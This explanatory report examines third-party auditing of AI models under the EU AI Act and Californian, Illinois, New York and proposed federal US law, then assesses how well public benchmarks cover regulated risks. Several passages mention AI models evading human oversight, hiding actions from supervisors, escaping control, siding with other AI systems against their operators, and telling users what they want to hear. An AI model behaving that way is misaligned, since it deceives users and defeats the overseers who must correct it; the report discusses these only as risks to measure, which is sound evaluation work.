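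By late November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, including how they had changed their risk assessments (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 6 December it was still assessing their replies, and formal investigations could open that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). In these reports, the Commission asks companies about outside evaluation but does not use it as a source of its own evidence.

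### Should outside assessment be the default?

Outside assessment of systemic risks is already the default, with exceptions, for providers that have signed the Code. The disagreement is about how far to trust providers that rely on an exception or haven't signed.

The main argument for making outside evaluation the default is that a provider has a strong interest in releasing its model and makes many of the decisions that affect the test result. It can choose an easy test or give up early, and a reader of the final report may not notice. If outside evaluation were optional, providers could also invite evaluators only when they expected good results. Under a default, a provider that skips outside evaluation has to explain why.

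In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three organisations that work on AI policy, complain that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, according to Uuk's summary. The signatories, who include the AI researcher Stuart Russell, want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as evaluation results. This would strengthen public oversight, but it doesn't necessarily support relying on private evaluators. Hungary has gone further and proposed placing EU safety teams inside the labs, according to Martino Lena.

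Providers also have good reason to be cautious about giving access. The version of a model with the fewest safeguards is the most useful to an evaluator and the most dangerous if stolen, and each additional organisation with access gives attackers another possible way in. The Code acknowledges this risk and allows evaluators to work on the provider's premises or hardware, which reduces the risk of theft but makes it easier for the provider to watch them.

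Whether there are enough evaluators depends heavily on how many models the rules cover. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. If 15 providers each released two models with systemic risk a year, and each model needed a 20-day test for each of four risks, testing would take 15 × 2 × 4 × 20 = 2,400 working days. At 220 working days a year, 11 teams could do it. That is probably manageable in theory, but releases may come in clusters, and a team of cyberattack experts can't fill in for a biology team.

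The same experts warned that hundreds of models might exceed the Act's computing threshold within a few years. Evaluating 200 models a year would require about 73 teams. Many of those models would be weaker than frontier models and might qualify as similarly safe, so the exception also leaves more of the scarce evaluators for the models that most need evaluation. But the exception works only if the provider's own benchmark comparison is sound.

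For the largest companies, delay is probably a bigger obstacle than cost, since four weeks of testing can feel long when a competitor is about to release a model. Smaller companies may find it harder to pay the fees and spare engineers for the work. They can ask the AI Office for support, but the Code says only that the Office "may" provide it.

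## What role do US laws give private evaluators?

US law has no general conformity assessment for AI models, so a private evaluator has no official procedure to replace. Rules for particular products still apply. Company C, for example, would have to take its medical software to the Food and Drug Administration. Some states are giving private auditors an official role. Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028, and California will designate and register auditors. A bill in Congress would require annual audits nationwide.

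Under these laws, an auditor mainly checks how a developer manages risk and whether it keeps its promises. An organisation that only sends prompts to a model and scores the answers would have to learn how to do these audits.

### California designates verifiers

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on 9 September 2026 (Fox-Sowell, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). SB 813 creates a status called "independent verification organization" (IVO), and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors. The state's Government Operations Agency will run both.

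The first law, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines an IVO as an AI auditor that the agency has designated for its expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems or models. Companies, universities and nonprofits can qualify as auditors. The university group with the cyberattack leaderboard could therefore apply, but the leaderboard alone might not be enough, because the law defines an auditor as someone who conducts audits on behalf of a third party and nobody commissioned the leaderboard.

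Applicants have to list the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use, so a state agency would at least look at a platform's tests before designating it. The European Commission welcomed COMPL-AI without such a check. But the agency designates the organisation, not the benchmark, and the law doesn't treat a high score on any test as proof of compliance.

The agency must consider, at a minimum, whether an IVO can assess risks and explain its methods, has staff with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest, and is independent of the company it assesses. The IVO may charge that company reasonable market rates, but its pay may not depend on the result.

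The agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the application requirements, the criteria and a procedure for suspending or removing an IVO. Grounds for it to consider include misrepresentation, poor record-keeping and cybersecurity lapses. The law sets no deadline for the first designation. Before then, the agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

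Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature, starting at least 12 months after designation. The report covers the IVO's methods, any relevant changes to its governance or funding, and changes to its application. It doesn't have to include assessment results, so legislators might not learn from these reports how many models had serious problems.

The law is unclear about what an IVO assesses. It describes a "covered AI audit" as one that examines the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI product needs to comply with state law. It defines an IVO as an auditor that conducts such audits, but another clause says an IVO doesn't have to audit compliance with state law in order to register. The legislators may have wanted to admit organisations that specialise in testing for dangerous capabilities. The agency will have to resolve this ambiguity when it writes the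 criteria.

SB 813 expressly states that it doesn't require anyone who develops, deploys or operates AI to engage an IVO or undergo an audit, although Fox-Sowell's article refers to "California's new audit requirements".

### What an audit is worth in a California court

An earlier version of SB 813 offered developers a much bigger reward. Private bodies would have certified AI systems, and certification could have given developers a legal presumption that helped protect them in civil lawsuits, according to LegiPlex's summary, *California Senate Bill SB813* (2026). This would have been the closest American counterpart to the EU's presumption of conformity, although it would have applied to liability for harm rather than permission to sell a product.

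The final law offers far less. Suppose fraudsters use company A's model to empty someone's bank account, and the victim sues A. If A had an audit done under a standard the agency has identified, that fact is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A can present the audit as evidence that it took care, but the victim can answer that the audit was superficial or that A ignored its recommendations, and the court decides.

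The clause concerns the fact that an audit took place, whatever its result, and doesn't mention benchmark scores. A could still try to introduce a good score under the ordinary rules of evidence, but SB 813 wouldn't help it do so.

The legislators also dropped a plan for a new state commission that would have written two sets of standards. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the minimum standards would have covered compliance with California law, and the advanced standards would have described systems that substantially exceeded its requirements. Under the final law, the agency must consider existing standards and best practices when it writes the criteria for IVOs, but it doesn't have to set a level of safety that a model must reach.

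### A register of auditors from 2029

AB 1405 is stricter in one respect, because from 1 January 2029 it bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a covered AI audit in California without registering (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Auditors must declare which state laws they audit against, any certifications they hold, the standards they apply and their basis for claiming that their methods are accurate. The agency publishes this information with a statement that registration isn't an endorsement.

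AB 1405 requires an audit team to have the necessary skills collectively, but an auditor registers by supplying information and paying a fee, without an examination. In Singapore, by contrast, a firm must demonstrate its ability before it is accredited. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the two California laws as creating a state licensing process for IVOs. "Licensing" is a generous term for the AB 1405 process, since a licence usually implies that somebody has checked the holder's competence.

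Most benchmark platforms probably won't need to register. COMPL-AI scores a model's answers, whereas a covered audit examines a company's controls or systems for complying with state law. But if LatticeFlow sold a company a report on whether its safeguards satisfied a California statute, LatticeFlow would be wise to register first. Some cases are unclear, such as a test of a content filter that state law requires, and the agency could adopt regulations to clarify them.

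A registered auditor must give the company a signed report with the results, the evidence for them and possible remedies for each deficiency. The report must also list the audit's limitations, including anything the auditor should have examined but couldn't. Neither California law gives auditors a right of access, so if A refuses to show an auditor its unreleased model, the auditor can only note the omission in the report or decline the job.

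The independence rules bar an auditor from auditing its own work or having a relationship with the company that could reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. The auditor also may not assign anyone who had a material role in the same matter at the company within the past 12 months. An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law only bars individuals from seeking or accepting a job there while they are taking part in the audit, so they could start negotiating for one as soon as their work on it ends.

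Licensed accountants must still register, but the law treats them as meeting its independence and reporting rules if they follow their profession's standards and the report covers the required subjects. If the agency decides an accountant has broken the law, it passes the case to the state's accountancy board to investigate. This treatment makes it easier for the big accounting firms to enter the market, though the profession's standards come mostly from financial work.

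The agency can investigate a report of misconduct, remove an auditor after giving them a chance to respond, and refer the case to the attorney general. The agency estimated that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025).

### Illinois makes the audit compulsory

Illinois' Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act became law in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that its audit duty has no equivalent in California or New York. The duty falls on "large frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. (Company B's hiring tool is a matter for other laws, such as New York City's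 on bias audits.)

Illinois's AI safety law requires a developer to hire an independent third party for an audit every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first meets the thresholds, whichever is later. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the auditor examines whether the developer complies with the law and whether its internal controls are adequate for compliance.

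Most of what the auditor checks comes from the developer's own framework, a public document on how it manages catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or escaping control.

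Suppose A promises in its framework to test every new model for biological risk and to treat a score above 60% as dangerous. The auditor can check whether A ran the test before release, whether it recorded the score correctly and whether a senior employee acted on it. The law doesn't require the auditor to judge whether 60% is the right threshold, so Martino Lena's criticism of the EU's system applies here too.

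Auditors get much better access in Illinois than in California. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the version the governor signed, gives the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can impose security measures, such as making the auditor read files on its premises without taking notes. Under the same text, neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result.

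Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, explain any material deviations, and describe the auditor's methods. Unless the redactions are extensive, that description will help outsiders judge how thorough the audit was.

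A public score could be useful evidence in such an audit. If A publishes a report describing its new model as weak at hacking, and the university leaderboard then ranks it first, the auditor has good reason to ask how A reached its conclusion. The auditor still has to audit A's controls, and A can't submit the leaderboard instead.

However, Illinois doesn't designate or register the auditors. The developer chooses one that has demonstrated competence, including experience working with people who know frontier-model safety. If the firm is plainly unsuitable, the attorney general could argue that the developer hasn't had the required audit. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the first-violation maximum is 0.2% of a year's sales, while the EU's ceiling would be €15 million.

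The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but few exist for frontier AI safety. The Transparency Coalition considers the voluntary risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) the only generally recognised one for AI. Illinois' first auditors will probably have to develop much of their method themselves.

### New York stops at disclosure

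New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, doesn't require audits. Legislators removed that requirement from the original bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Governor Kathy Hochul later signed amendments that added reporting and registration duties, as MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* reported in March 2026.

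The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires large frontier developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, when they release a model, to summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that hired no evaluator could presumably say so and still comply. But that would be embarrassing if its competitors had all hired one, so the disclosure might create some pressure to do the same. California's 2025 law on frontier AI similarly requires developers to publish their safety practices.

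(Levi and colleagues compare Illinois with New York's older thresholds. The amended RAISE Act has the same figures as Illinois, including 50 casualties instead of 100, and no longer requires $100 million in computing costs.)

New York could go somewhat further through a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which can make rules and may consider additional reporting or publication duties. The office could perhaps require developers to publish more about what evaluators saw and found. An order to hire an auditor would be harder to justify, because the clause on additional duties mentions information, not audits. From 2028, the office will also publish annual reports in which it can recommend changes to the law.

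| | California | Illinois | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a large developer have an audit? | No | Yes, annually from 2028 | No |
| Does the state vet the auditor? | It designates IVOs and registers other auditors | No, the developer chooses | No |
| Does the auditor have a right of access? | No | Yes, to materials reasonably necessary | No |
| What effect does an audit have? | Relevant in court if it follows an identified standard | Fulfils the audit duty | None specified |
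| Main start dates | IVO criteria by 2028, registration from 2029 | 2028 | 2027 |

Virginia may add a fourth approach, licensing AI auditors. The Transparency Coalition reports that the state has directed a legislative commission to study such licensing, and that the study could lead to a bill in early 2027.

California's and Illinois' schemes would complement each other well, since California sets rules for auditors and Illinois requires companies to hire them. But Illinois' hiring requirement starts a year before California's registration requirement, and a California IVO has no special status in Illinois. Its designation might persuade the Illinois attorney general that it is competent, but wouldn't be conclusive.

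### The federal bill that OpenAI partly supports

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Its table of contents lists a section on audits by "independent verification organizations", a term California also uses. The draft could also override several state laws on AI developers, including three on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

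The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* explains that one part of the draft became a separate bill in July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, as it is called in full, would set duties that depend on a developer's size and include risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits. According to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, it would also create a single national standard to prevent a patchwork of state rules.

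The summary in PolicyRisk's *HR9925* describes annual audits, licensed independent verifiers, and an emergency power for the Commerce Secretary to suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Together, these would go further than any of the three states' laws, because the government would vet the auditors, developers would have to use them, and an official could stop a dangerous model.

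OpenAI publicly supported parts of the bill on 15 September 2026, when its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed the audit proposal at a meeting with lawmakers in Washington. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* notes that OpenAI had supported state AI laws before but never a federal requirement for third-party assessment. The company could benefit from the bill, since one national standard would probably be cheaper to follow than several state laws. That is a reason to look closely at what the national standard would replace, though not an argument against the audits.

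The bill has made little visible progress. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) recorded only its introduction on 23 July, with three sponsors from each party, and its referral to two House committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. At the end of October, the Transparency Coalition still described audits against federal law as something for the future. If the House and Senate don't pass the bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

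Passing the federal bill could temporarily reduce auditing. If Congress overrode Illinois' law in 2027 and the Commerce Department then needed two years to license verifiers, developers would have no mandatory audit in 2028. Illinois' engrossed bill avoids this problem by letting a developer comply through a federal law, regulation or guidance document only if it requires third-party audits at least substantially equivalent to Illinois' own.

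### The government's own tests

The federal government also tests models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has agreements with five developers and has carried out more than 40 evaluations. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed the first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. The developers take part voluntarily, and a CAISI evaluation doesn't certify a model.

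CAISI has no statute of its own. According to DLA Piper, the June discussion draft would change this by including an older bipartisan proposal for the Commerce Secretary to appoint a director who would oversee evaluations of American and rival countries' AI systems. Until Congress passes something like it, an administration can change CAISI's tasks fairly easily.

An executive order of June 2026 gave government testing a larger role in cybersecurity. It provides for classified benchmarks of models' cyber capabilities and a government review of up to 30 days before release. That limit is close to the 20 business days suggested in the EU's Code of Practice, but US developers can decline the review.

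Keeping these benchmarks secret makes it harder for developers to train models on the tasks and avoids giving criminals a set of working attacks. But outside researchers can't check a classified benchmark for faulty questions or reproduce its results, so they have to trust the officials who run it.

CAISI was also reportedly told to stop publishing its reviews of models, and it is unclear whether that instruction still applies. It had previously published some findings, including a 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and other evaluators could compare their own results with these reports.

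If official results stay secret, buyers and journalists will rely more on public scores, whether or not they are accurate. Suppose the university leaderboard finds that A's model completes 20% of its hacking tasks, while CAISI, using better tools and a version of the model without safeguards, gets it to complete 70% of similar tasks. A and the government know that the public figure is misleading, but a hospital choosing a model doesn't. If CAISI published even an approximate result, the university group could work out what its test had missed.

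A could also publicise the 20% and keep quiet about the 70%, though state law might limit this. Both New York and Illinois forbid frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Using a low public score to reassure people while withholding a much worse official result could violate that rule. But the state would first have to learn of the official result, and an Illinois auditor may be the most likely to find it.

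A good CAISI result doesn't replace the Illinois audit, because CAISI tests what a model can do, while the audit examines whether the developer follows its own framework and the law.

### The case for private verifiers and the case against

The main reason to use private verifiers is that governments don't have enough people who can do the work. A frontier developer's own staff often know the most about its models, and a private firm can hire people with similar skills without waiting for a legislature to approve new posts. According to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*, SB 813's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, and its sponsor, Fathom, want outside experts to check whether safeguards work, so that the public doesn't have to rely on developers alone. Fathom has a stake in the idea, since the California Office of Senate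 Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names it as the source of the bill.

Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report written with colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, supports a similar division of labour. Developers would design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies would verify their claims. The report concludes that California needs a stronger evaluation and assessment ecosystem. (One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.)

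California's timetable weakens the argument that licensed verifiers offer speed. A private firm may be able to adopt a new test in weeks, but the state has given itself until 2028 to write the criteria for IVOs and until 2029 to open its register. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) favours mandatory transparency as the starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Disclosure duties can start sooner, as New York's timetable shows, but they don't settle who checks whether the disclosures are true.

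The strongest objection is that the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither California nor Illinois allows a fee that depends on the result, but an auditor also wants next year's contract. If only six companies meet Illinois' thresholds, losing one could cost a specialist auditor a sixth of its market. A strict auditor risks losing a developer to a more lenient competitor, and Illinois' engrossed bill doesn't prevent developers from switching.

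The Transparency Coalition thinks reputation can keep auditors honest. It compares them to the big accounting firms and points out that Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving the energy company Enron's accounts. The threat of ruin is a real incentive, but it didn't stop Arthur Andersen from approving those accounts. An AI auditor's mistakes may also be harder to notice, since a model with poor safeguards can go years without causing a catastrophe.

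The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) is more cautious than the Coalition. The civil liberties group accepts that outside assessment could involve fewer conflicts of interest and more kinds of expertise than purely internal reviews. But it warns that evaluations often fail to measure what their designers intend, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. A licence can't fix either problem, and may hide both if buyers assume that a licensed verifier must have reliable tests.

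Industry groups including TechCA opposed AB 1405 in 2025, while Oakland Privacy and the Transparency Coalition supported it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405*. Companies and campaigners don't always disagree about audits, since OpenAI now supports mandatory audits at the federal level.

Neither state oversees the auditors closely. California's agency can investigate when somebody reports misconduct, but AB 1405 doesn't require it to inspect a sample of audits or repeat any. The people best placed to notice a careless audit are often at the company that benefited from it or among the auditor's employees, whom the law protects if they report it. Illinois relies on the attorney general to notice problems in a redacted report.

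Regular spot checks would help. A state could have a second team repeat one audit in ten without telling the first auditor which one. It could also choose the auditor itself, as the European Commission can when it appoints experts under Article 92. Either would cost more than keeping a register, and the second team would need the same expertise whose scarcity led the states to use private auditors.

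## Do public benchmarks measure what the law asks about?

Public benchmarks measure only part of what the law covers. They extensively test knowledge, refusals of harmful requests and a few kinds of bias, but they barely test for some of the dangers named in the EU's rules for the most capable models. A good score on a test labelled "bias" or "safety" may also reflect a model's general ability more than its developer's work on bias or safety.

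A test has construct validity if it measures the property it is named for. A set of valid tests can still lack coverage, meaning that it leaves out some property the law names.

BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, has a problem with construct validity. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype, or it may be bad at noticing that information is missing. The researchers tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that ranking the models by BBQ accuracy gives an order closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests. A developer could therefore raise its model's BBQ accuracy by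 improving the model's reasoning, without addressing stereotypes. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers report for new commercial models.

MMLU, a large collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, is an example of poor coverage. It may be a valid test of academic knowledge, but even with more exam questions it wouldn't test whether a model can hide its actions from the people supervising it, which is one of the capabilities listed in the GPAI Code of Practice.

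Many benchmarks are published without evidence that they measure what they are supposed to. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers gave such evidence, and only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Most papers defined the property they tested, but almost half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Even a test that fits the researchers' definition of harmlessness may not fit the legislators'.

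### Sorting 194,955 questions

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, August 2025) is the most detailed study of coverage under the AI Act. It used a language model to sort every question from six benchmarks by the Code's list of 13 capabilities (what a model can do) and nine propensities (what it tends to do). Five of the benchmarks are among those that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google report, and the sixth is the newer Humanity's Last Exam.

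To check the sorting, the researchers labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand and compared three language models' labels with the human ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the humans most, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. GPT-4.1 reached 0.67 and 0.74. Gemini then labelled the full set.

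| Benchmark | What it asks about | Questions | Labelled "hallucination" | Labelled "reliability" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Academic and professional exams | 115,700 | 77% | 24% |
| BBQ | Social bias | 58,492 | 7% | 1% |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday reasoning | 10,962 | 83% | 7% |
| Big Bench Hard | Difficult reasoning tasks | 6,511 | 36% | 73% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level knowledge | 2,500 | 74% | 74% |
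| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 790 | 93% | 7% |
| **Average** | | | **61.6%** | **31.2%** |

The two averages, the study's best-known figures, give each benchmark equal weight, so MMLU doesn't dominate them despite its size. Prandi and colleagues describe them as shares of the questions relevant to regulation, but by their own counts, the figures are shares of all the questions in each benchmark. A question can carry several labels, so the shares for different labels can add up to more than 100%.

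None of the 194,955 questions tested whether a model can evade human oversight, replicate or improve itself, or carry out AI research autonomously, and none concerned collusion or conflict between AI systems. Gemini found 31 questions on offensive cyber capabilities, 17 on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons and five on autonomy. Handling images and other media was the best-covered capability, with 9,502 questions, but most of these only describe something visual in words, such as a diagram in a geometry problem.

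The team also grouped the labels under the Code's four systemic risks. By this count, 88.2% of the questions relate to harmful manipulation, 1.7% to CBRN risks, 0.8% to cyberattacks and 0.4% to loss of control.

The 88.2% figure for manipulation is misleading because it includes every question about hallucination or bias. A model that gets the date of a battle wrong, for example, isn't manipulating anyone. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, concern the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive, so manipulation is hardly better covered than the other three risks.

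### How far the finding holds

The agreement figures are weak evidence about the rare categories. If only 17 of almost 195,000 questions concern CBRN weapons, a sample of 597 will probably contain none of them, so it can't be used to check how reliably Gemini recognises one. Gemini also missed about a quarter of the capability labels that the humans had assigned. "Very few" is therefore a safer reading than "zero", though the overall picture would change only if Gemini had missed thousands of questions.

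Some labels look wrong. Gemini labeled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as testing a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, though they are hard academic questions. It gave the "hallucination" label to the same number, which suggests that it attached the same set of labels to most of the exam. The "harmful use" label accounts for more than half of the 1.7% for CBRN risks, so that figure is probably too high.

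(The MMLU exam itself has only about 16,000 questions. Most of the 115,700 probably come from practice material distributed with it, which developers don't use for the scores they publish.)

The choice of benchmarks matters more than these errors. Four of the six mainly test knowledge and reasoning, so a benchmark like CommonsenseQA wouldn't be expected to reveal whether a model could copy itself to another server. The researchers left out SecureBio, a biology test, although their own survey found that OpenAI and Anthropic report results on it. They also left out the specialised, often confidential evaluations that organisations such as METR and Apollo Research carry out for developers, on the grounds that these aren't part of standard public reporting. The study therefore shows that a few famous benchmarks can't replace the risk assessment in the Code, but not that nobody tests for these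 dangers.

The list of capabilities and propensities comes from drafts of the Code, which the final text replaced in July 2025. The study's four risks match those in the final Code, so the broad result carries over, but exact counts would require sorting the questions again by the final list. According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), that list makes almost no reference to fundamental rights beyond a limited one under manipulation. BBQ's 58,492 questions are therefore marginal to what company A has to assess under the Code.

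Ordinary capability tests are suitable for one part of the Act. Article 51, as quoted in *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), classes a model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with technical tools "including indicators and benchmarks". A high score on a difficult exam can help show that the model's provider has extra duties, but not that the provider has fulfilled them.

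### Newer tests of the same four risks

Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues partly filled the gap in September 2026 with *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*. They sorted 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks under the Code's four risks and tested 18 models. The items include detailed requests for help with CBRN weapons, requests for working attack code, and tasks in which the model has to persuade people for an unethical purpose. Public tests therefore exist for at least three of the four risks.

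Most of these benchmarks, however, measure whether a model refuses rather than what it can do. The dashboard uses AgentHarm, a collection of harmful tasks for AI agents, without giving the model any tools, so the result shows whether the model agrees to commit fraud but not whether it could succeed. The dashboard does include a multiple-choice test of weapons knowledge, but only as a diagnostic that doesn't count towards the grade.

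The dashboard uses a single benchmark to assess loss of control. The benchmark has models choose between fixed answers to questions such as whether they want power or would side with other AI systems against the people running them. These questions measure attitudes and can't show whether a model is able to evade oversight, so the most worrying gap reported in Bench-2-CoP remains. Emmerson and colleagues acknowledge that coverage is uneven and don't intend the dashboard to certify models as safe or compliant.

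Better benchmarks would help less with the rules for high-risk systems. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) classifies the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's high-risk chapter and finds that only a minority directly address risks specific to AI. Most are duties to organise and document something.

### What counts as accurate?

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy". A platform can easily count right answers, but *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) shows that somebody first has to decide which errors matter most, and that the Act leaves this decision open.

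They use the example of software that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Suppose two systems, Red and Blue, each examine 10,000 people, of whom 100 have melanoma. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found | 95 | 60 |
| Melanomas missed | 5 | 40 |
| False alarms | 900 | 100 |
| Healthy people correctly cleared | 9,000 | 9,800 |
| **Accuracy** (correct results ÷ all results) | **90.95%** | **98.6%** |
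| **Recall** (melanomas found ÷ all melanomas) | **95%** | **60%** |

Blue has higher accuracy and Red has higher recall. A program that labeled everyone healthy would detect no cancer, yet its accuracy would be 99%, higher than either.

Which system is better depends on how bad a missed melanoma is compared with a false alarm, which the data don't measure. Red catches 35 more cancers than Blue but raises 800 more false alarms, or about 23 for each extra cancer caught. Red is better if one missed cancer is worse than 23 needless referrals, and otherwise Blue is. Some ethicists would reject this calculation because it puts a patient's death and a clinic's workload on the same scale.

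Choosing a combined score also means deciding how much each metric should count. The popular F1 score, for example, balances recall against precision, which is the share of alarms that are correct. A reader who sees only the F1 score can't tell which kind of error the system makes. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues therefore think that reporting the metrics separately makes a provider's choices easier to check.

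The choice of test data can also reverse the ranking. If a platform tests Red and Blue on 500 people with melanoma and 500 without, and both make errors at the same rates as before, Red's accuracy rises to about 93% and Blue's falls to about 80%. A balanced test set makes sense for comparing how well the systems recognise cancer, but it is a poor guide to how many people a screening programme would falsely alarm.

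The data also has to represent the patients. Melanoma can look different in different populations, so a provider may want the right proportions of sexes, ages and ethnic groups. When these categories are combined, there may be very few images of, say, older Black women, and an average score can hide poor results for them. The provider has to decide which groups to represent well.

Then somebody has to set a threshold. Software that replaces a dermatologist's check-up should arguably do at least as well as a dermatologist, but a lower threshold may be enough for software that only helps a general practitioner decide whom to refer.

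The Act requires providers to document their metrics and explain why they are appropriate, but it doesn't prescribe any. Article 15 also tells the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, though their form is uncertain. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the planned European standard on accuracy to describe a procedure for making these choices but leave most of them to providers. This is probably unavoidable for a law that covers everything from exam marking to medical devices. A platform that publishes one accuracy figure with a green tick has therefore made several decisions that the legislators didn't make.

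### Safety scores that follow capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* whether better scores on safety benchmarks reflect any work on safety. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting general improvements in AI as progress on safety.

The researchers first tested chat models on 12 capability benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to combine the results into one capability score per model, which captured about 71% of the variation between models. Finally, they compared how the models ranked on this score with how they ranked on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means more capable models tend to do worse on the safety benchmark.

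ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, had a correlation of 82.2% with capability, and TruthfulQA had a correlation of 81.2%. For comparison, the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate with each other at 81.5%. On this evidence, ETHICS and TruthfulQA were close to being capability tests themselves.

Results differed on other safety benchmarks. More capable models were more inclined to repeat the answer a user seemed to want (−66.8%). On BBQ, the correlation was 76.8% when the passage contained the answer and −37.3% when it didn't, as with Maria and John. BBQ included the questions with answers in the passage only for comparison, but Google DeepMind still reported results on those questions as a safety metric.

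A test can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capability. If more capable medical software gives fewer wrong answers, patients are safer, and Article 15 requires accuracy in any case. The problem arises when a provider offers the score as evidence of something else. Article 55 requires A to mitigate systemic risks, and training a larger model isn't mitigation. It may improve A's TruthfulQA score while also making the model more useful to an attacker.

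Research from 2026 by Desai and colleagues supports the warning but complicates it. They found that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour often had more in common with capability tests than with other benchmarks of the same kind. Tests with the same safety label often ranked models quite differently. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, using the same scoring method predicted similar rankings better than covering the same subject did. The researchers point out that weak agreement doesn't prove the tests are bad, since "safety" may consist of several properties that aren't correlated. But a buyer can't assume that two "safety" scores measure the same thing.

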